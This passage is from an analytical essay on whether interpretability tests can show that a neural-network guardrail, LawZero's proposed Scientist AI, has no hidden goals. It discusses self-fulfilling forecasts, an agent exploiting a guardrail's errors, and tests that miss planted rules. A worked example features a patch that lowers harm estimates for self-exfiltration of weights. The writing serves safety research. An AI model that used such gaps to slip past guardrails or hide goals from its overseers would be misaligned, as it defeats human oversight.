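1. The core of the network is message passing.
2. The core and the known patches together account for the network's behaviour.
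3. No patch selects outputs for their consequences.
4. The patches do not do this in combination either, whether with each other or with the core.

Together these premises imply that the network is not an agent. But researchers could have excellent evidence that the core is message passing and almost none about how the patches interact.

### The evidence each premise needs

Researchers cannot show that the network's core is message passing by checking that its probabilities match those from message passing. They would have to find the messages inside the network, replace some of them, and check that later messages change as the message-passing equation requires.

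They would also have to find out what the nodes stand for, because even correct message passing can select an answer because of the answer's effects. Suppose the graph has a node for the network's own answer, "safe" or "unsafe", and another for whether a project goes ahead. The project goes ahead 90% of the time after "safe" and 10% of the time after "unsafe". If the network treats "goes ahead" as already observed, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, belief propagation gives "safe" a probability of 0.9. This calculation uses no information about whether the project is safe.

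The premise about coverage must hold on every input that the non-agency claim is about. A faithfulness score cannot establish this because it is only an average.

A patch that only forecasts consequences is compatible with the third premise. The premise is false only if an answer's expected effects change that answer even though those effects are irrelevant to the question.

Training a network for accuracy doesn't always determine which forecast it gives. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit developing Scientist AI, gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then, playing for Brazil, loses on purpose. A network that only publishes forecasts could also make its own forecast come true. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, because customers would withdraw their money.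 Both forecasts are accurate, so a patch that favours one of the outcomes could decide which one the network gives. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the network how likely failure would be under each possible forecast. Separate software then chooses between the forecasts that would be accurate, using rules that people can inspect.

Testing patches one at a time cannot establish the premise about combinations, because the Sokoban network's search consists of narrow rules that do not search individually. Two hundred patches form 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. Researchers could not test them all, so they would need to know which patches use each other's results. Scientist AI's inference network would have no memory between questions, which would stop its patches from building up a plan over several answers, but a rule could still slant every answer of a certain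 kind without memory.

### Four kinds of patch

How a patch affects the argument depends on why it exists. Some patches repair a known flaw in the algorithm, some are approximations that the architecture requires, some are shortcuts learned from the training data, and the rest are unexplained.

Repairs support the argument because the flaw explains why the patch exists and how large it should be. On the triangle of towns, a repair should lower the estimate from 0.85 to 0.80. It should do nothing on a graph without loops and raise the estimate where a loop makes belief propagation underconfident. If a supposed repair lowers 0.85 to 0.77, the loop accounts for 0.05 of the drop, and researchers still have to explain the other 0.03.

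Approximations forced by the architecture also do little to weaken the argument that a network has no goals, because researchers can derive them from the network's design, as with the attention layer that adds up separate corrections, and check whether they change when the design does. But they make some answers wrong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, Bengio pointed out that a very capable agent could look for proposed actions on which a guardrail gives the wrong answer. The guardrail's errors would then help the agent pursue its goal, even if the guardrail had no goal itself.

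Shortcuts are harder to judge because the data can contain other people's goals. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) note in *The Scientist AI* that people write to persuade, entertain or coordinate, and that a predictor trained directly on their text also learns how they pursue these purposes. For example, if companies usually describe their own projects as harmless, a network might learn to give low estimates of harm to anything written in a company's style. These low estimates would benefit the companies, even though nothing in the network works out what effects they will have. Scientist AI's training data would instead record that a company said its project was harmless, and the network would have to infer whether that was true.

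Whether such a shortcut counts as a goal depends partly on the definition. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By their standard, a classifier has a preference if its designers give one class double weight in training. Doubling the weight of harmful cases would raise the estimate for an action with a 20% chance of harm to 33%, because the odds would change from 1:4 to 2:4. The classifier would be a biased guardrail, but it would not have a goal in the sense used here, because it doesn't choose its answer to bring anything about.

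An unexplained patch neither supports nor refutes the argument. The largest effect the patch could have on an answer matters most, and it can be far greater than the average effect. By this standard, an unexplained positive weight in a min-sum decoder is fairly harmless, because it cannot reverse a message. If a patch can change any answer by any amount, the premise about patches remains unproven, even if the patch seems to act rarely.

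### What a hidden goal would cost

Unexplained patches would be less worrying if there were good reasons to think training rarely produces hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues gave two such reasons in 2025.

One concerns the length of theories. Scientist AI would weigh many theories about the world, and it would start by giving longer theories less weight. Let $T$ be an honest theory and $T'$ the same theory with $k$ extra bits that describe a hidden goal. After the data $D$, their relative probability is

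$$\frac{P(T' \mid D)}{P(T \mid D)} = 2^{-k} \cdot \frac{P(D \mid T')}{P(D \mid T)}.$$

If both theories predict the data equally well, ten extra bits make $T'$ 1,024 times less likely than $T$. Bengio and colleagues expect elaborate goals to need many more than ten bits. They also expect the additions to make the theory's predictions worse, which would lower its probability further.

The other reason is that computation is scarce. The inference network never has enough capacity to approximate every probability perfectly, so using some of it to plan a takeover would make other answers less accurate. Bengio and colleagues argue that the same scarcity affects the choice of theories. Quantum physics is in principle more accurate than chemistry, but its equations take too much computation to use for large molecules, so a system with limited computation will rely more on chemical theories. It would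 similarly rely less on a theory that required a lot of extra planning.

The factor of 1,024 applies to the theories that the system considers. It is much less relevant to patches, which are in the weights of the network that answers questions. Those weights take up the same space whatever they compute, and ordinary training does not penalize a network for each bit of a rule.

Even for theories, a ten-bit penalty, which is a factor of 1,024, is small if the addition improves predictions. An addition that makes each observation 1% more likely makes up for the penalty after about 700 observations, since $1.01^{700}$ is slightly more than 1,024. This helps Bengio and colleagues' argument in one way, because a repair for loops would soon make up for its penalty and a useless goal never would. But a goal might also need fewer bits than they expect. A theory that predicts people's behaviour already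 has to describe how people plan. If it describes 1,024 kinds of planner, picking one takes only ten bits, plus whatever is needed to connect that planner to the answers.

There may also be many such goals. If 500 goals each needed ten extra bits, the theories containing them would together have nearly half the weight of the honest theory. Many of these goals would shift the answers in different directions, so averaging over the theories would cancel part of their effect. Less of it might cancel in a network that approximates the average poorly.

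The argument from scarce computation does apply to the network, but the evidence on it is mixed. Trained networks often have spare capacity. He, Jenne and colleagues' reachability circuit used only a tiny part of its network, and Llama3-8B could usually still do arithmetic without the neurons for one rule. But these tasks are much simpler than predicting the world, so a network like the one Scientist AI needs might have much less spare capacity.

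Learned repairs are evidence that training pushes a network towards accuracy, and so is the shrinking of the shortcut channel in Ye and colleagues' networks. This pressure should also remove a goal that makes the network's answers worse in training, but it has little effect on a rule that is inactive on nearly all training examples, if the network has room for it. In a network with both this pressure and spare capacity, most patches are probably there because they help, but some useless ones may survive.

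Bengio and colleagues themselves presented the argument as a reason to think hidden goals unlikely, and added that more research was needed.

### Why dangerous predictors might be rare

Bengio has since become more confident. Fortune (2026) quoted him in January as "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. That claim doesn't cover how to check whether a particular network has them.

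In March, Fornasiere and colleagues based the argument on the training process instead of the length of theories. A network with random weights has no coherent goal, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices that are unlikely to arise by chance. The ideal predictor that training is meant to produce has no goal either. The danger is that the network acquires one during training. To prevent this, they want training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no training signal depends on the consequences of the network's answers. They acknowledge that the finished network may still have "unstated implicit preferences", and hope that making the system give explicit causal reasons will expose them.

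The 2026 predictor paper turned this into a theorem. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind a guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount, compared with giving no answers at all. They group all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let $R$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are random, and let $C$ be the most that training can multiply that share. Then

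$$\Pr(\text{training produces a dangerous predictor}) \leq C \cdot R.$$

If $R$ were one in a million and $C$ were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. The proof is short, but it is difficult to show that $R$ and $C$ are small, and nobody can calculate either in practice.

Bengio and colleagues argue that $R$ is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 replies to each of 100 users to cause such harm. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction $10^{-20000}$ of predictors would make all 10,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

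Findings from inside networks suggest that independence between errors would be a very poor assumption. For example, many different sums share the neurons that Du and colleagues edited. In the same way, one rule that lowers the estimated harm of every friendly reply could cause all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 had such a rule, at least one in 1,000 would make all of those errors. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of rarity can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect the training loss. They also require training to give reasonable weight to questions about safety, so a broad slant would raise the loss. The theorem is therefore most convincing for rules that would clearly affect the training loss, and weaker for a rule that acts only on questions training hardly covers.

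The theorem is also about harm rather than goals. A predictor would count as dangerous if it had a shortcut that happened to cause the harm, but not if it had a goal it could never advance. LawZero's announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), therefore has a title that is stronger than the result. Bengio and colleagues are still concerned about an optimiser in the weights, but argue that it would have to be visible in the system's explanations or produce a sustained, coordinated pattern of errors.

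Critics doubt that the distinction between predictors and agents is sharp enough to support these arguments. A commenter on a forum post about the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues pointed out that a program that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player once someone labels its outputs as moves. The commenter also objected that several models of the world may fit the data equally well, and that a very capable system could choose between them based on the answers they give.

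In Fornasiere and colleagues' design, the system is meant to avoid this by averaging over such models instead of choosing one. If one model gives an action a 2% chance of harm, another gives it 40%, and both fit the data equally well, the right estimate is 21%. But the 2025 paper concedes that a network can overlook a good theory altogether. A network that missed the 40% model would answer 2%, and a guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the action. A network that chose the 2% model because of its effects would give the same answer, so researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which had happened.

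Another reader defended the direction of the proposal, arguing that dangerous agents are most likely when training rewards outcomes over long periods of close contact with the world, and much less likely when it rewards only the answers themselves. That seems right, and it is a reason to start with a low probability of hidden goals in a network rewarded only for its answers, but it doesn't provide a way to detect them.

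### A network with 97% coverage

A hypothetical example with invented numbers shows how far tests could take the argument. A network serves as a guardrail with a threshold of 5%. Researchers have found a core of belief propagation and 200 patches in it, and have explained 180 of the patches: 90 repairs, 60 approximations and 30 shortcuts. When they keep the core and these 180 patches and set everything else to its average activity, the network retains 97% of its performance.

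One of the 20 unexplained patches looks suspicious. It lowers the estimate for some software changes from 7% to 3%, so the guardrail allows changes it would otherwise block.

#### Ablating the patches

The researchers first switch off each patch. Without the patches that repair belief propagation, its errors return only on graphs with loops, which confirms that those patches correct for loops. Switching off the suspicious patch makes the network slightly less accurate on ordinary software changes, so that patch has an ordinary use, though this doesn't rule out another.

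Ablating most of the other unexplained patches makes no measurable difference. These patches might do nothing, they might act only on rare inputs, or two of them might do the same job, so that ablating either one alone changes nothing. The researchers test all 190 pairs of unexplained patches for this kind of duplication, but they do not test larger groups.

#### Varying the consequences

Next they keep the evidence about an action fixed and change the consequences of the network's estimate. In one version of the question, an estimate above 5% blocks the action. In another, the software stores the estimate and nobody acts on it. The network has to estimate how likely harm is if somebody carries out the action, so the correct answer is the same in both versions.

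This test comes close to LawZero's definition of caring about consequences, which is that an output's consequences in some way influence the output. The researchers run 10,000 such pairs and find no difference above one percentage point. If the pairs are a random sample of the network's normal questions, the researchers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of those questions are affected by such differences. A guardrail that answers a million questions a day could still give up to 300 slanted answers daily.

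A negative result means little if the network ignores the sentence about what will happen to its answer. So the researchers also ask the network how likely it is that somebody will read the estimate. If this forecast changes between the versions, the network is using the information when it is relevant.

A difference between the versions would not prove that the network had a goal, either. The network might give lower estimates when a decision is involved because, in the training data, people asked for decisions mainly about harmless actions. To tell the two apart, the researchers could reverse the rule, so that the software allows only actions with estimates above 5%. A network with the goal of getting an action allowed should then raise its estimate, while one that had only learned the pattern in the training data should still lower it.

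Bengio and colleagues define a stricter version of this idea. They require a consequence-invariant predictor to treat future events the same way after any relabelling that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. Because the rules are the same above and below zero, a predictor that gives an upward move a probability of 60% at −3 must give a downward move 60% at 3. A predictor steering towards 5 would favour upward moves at both points and fail the test. One steering towards zero would pass, because it would favour upward moves at −3 and downward moves at 3 to the same degree.

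Bengio and colleagues therefore present this as a specification, not a practical test. Researchers need a suitable symmetry to find a violation, and most real situations have no obvious one. Ordinary errors can also break the symmetry, so the imagined network would almost certainly fail the strict version whether or not it had a goal.

#### Trying unusual inputs

The researchers then look for inputs where training did little to constrain the network's answers. Contradictory questions are good inputs to try first. A conditional probability is one probability divided by another, and both are zero if the evidence is impossible. Any answer then fits the training objective, as Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025, so hidden influences could affect which answer the network gives.

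On unusual inputs, the explained parts account for only 85% of the imagined network's performance. Claims based on the 97% figure therefore don't apply to those inputs, though the drop isn't evidence of a goal.

The suspicious patch responds to the phrase "routine maintenance". When a request includes that phrase, the patch lowers the estimate for copying the network's own weights to an outside server from 40% to 22%. This would be alarming by itself, but the patch has the same effect on the log-odds when the action is demolishing a bridge, so it seems to respond to the label rather than the outcome.

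#### Retraining

Finally, the researchers retrain the network on examples in which "routine maintenance" no longer predicts that an action is harmless. If the patch is a shortcut learned from the data, it should shrink, as the degree rule did in Ye and colleagues' networks when the training graphs changed. A repair for loops should stay, because the new examples still contain loops. An approximation forced by attention should also stay, unless the researchers change the architecture too.

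The patch disappears, which is good evidence that it was a shortcut. That leaves 19 unexplained patches. But retraining has produced a different network. Gibson and colleagues found that even networks with the same design and data can form different circuits, so the researchers have to check the new network for patches the old one did not have.

### From no sign of goals to no goals

After all these tests, the researchers could draw conclusions of very different strength. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

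| Conclusion | Evidence it needs | The imagined network |
|---|---|---|
| There is no sign of goals on the tested inputs | Tests that could have found one | Yes |
| Consequences rarely affect answers to ordinary questions | A large random sample of such questions | Yes, within the measured limit |
| The explained part does not choose answers for their effects | Causal tests of the core, the explained patches and their combinations | Partly, because larger combinations remain untested |
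| No hidden goal can change a decision on a stated class of inputs | A worst-case limit on everything unexplained | No |
| The network has no goals | An explanation that covers every component, combination and input | No |

The second and third conclusions are hard to rank. The statistical conclusion covers the whole network but only for familiar questions. The conclusion about the explained part could hold for every question, but it leaves out 3% of the performance.

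The first conclusion is more reassuring if a goal was unlikely beforehand and the tests are good at finding one. Suppose training gives 1% of such networks a hidden goal, and the tests would find it 90% of the time. A clean result then lowers the probability of a hidden goal to about 0.1%. If the tests would find it only half the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 0.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, although researchers could estimate the detection rate by running the tests on networks they had deliberately given a goal. Tests of this kind can miss rare behaviour that someone has planted in a network.

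Bengio and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own theorem. Finding many dangerous predictors among those with similar training loss would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but finding none would not establish it.

Researchers could reach the fourth conclusion without explaining every patch if they could prove that the unexplained parts never change the log-odds of harm by more than 0.2. Those parts could then reduce an estimate of 5% to no lower than 4.1%. If the software blocked every action with an estimate above 4.1%, no goal hidden in the unexplained parts could get an action past the guardrail when the explained parts put its risk above 5%. The lower threshold would cause a few more false alarms. Current methods cannot prove such a limit for a large trained network unless its designers build the limit into the architecture.

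A simpler option is to remove the unexplained parts. If the core and the explained patches keep 97% of the performance, engineers could use them alone and accept the loss. Researchers would then only have to show that their descriptions of these parts are right and that the parts don't pursue a goal together. Finding out which cases make up the lost 3% would be important, because a small average loss could include most of the rare and serious cases that a guardrail exists to catch.

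Even the strongest conclusion about the absence of goals would apply only to the network. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio explained that people can turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it which actions would achieve a goal. LawZero plans to build such agents too, with their goals stated openly in the surrounding software. Inspecting those goals should be much easier than finding a goal among the network's patches.
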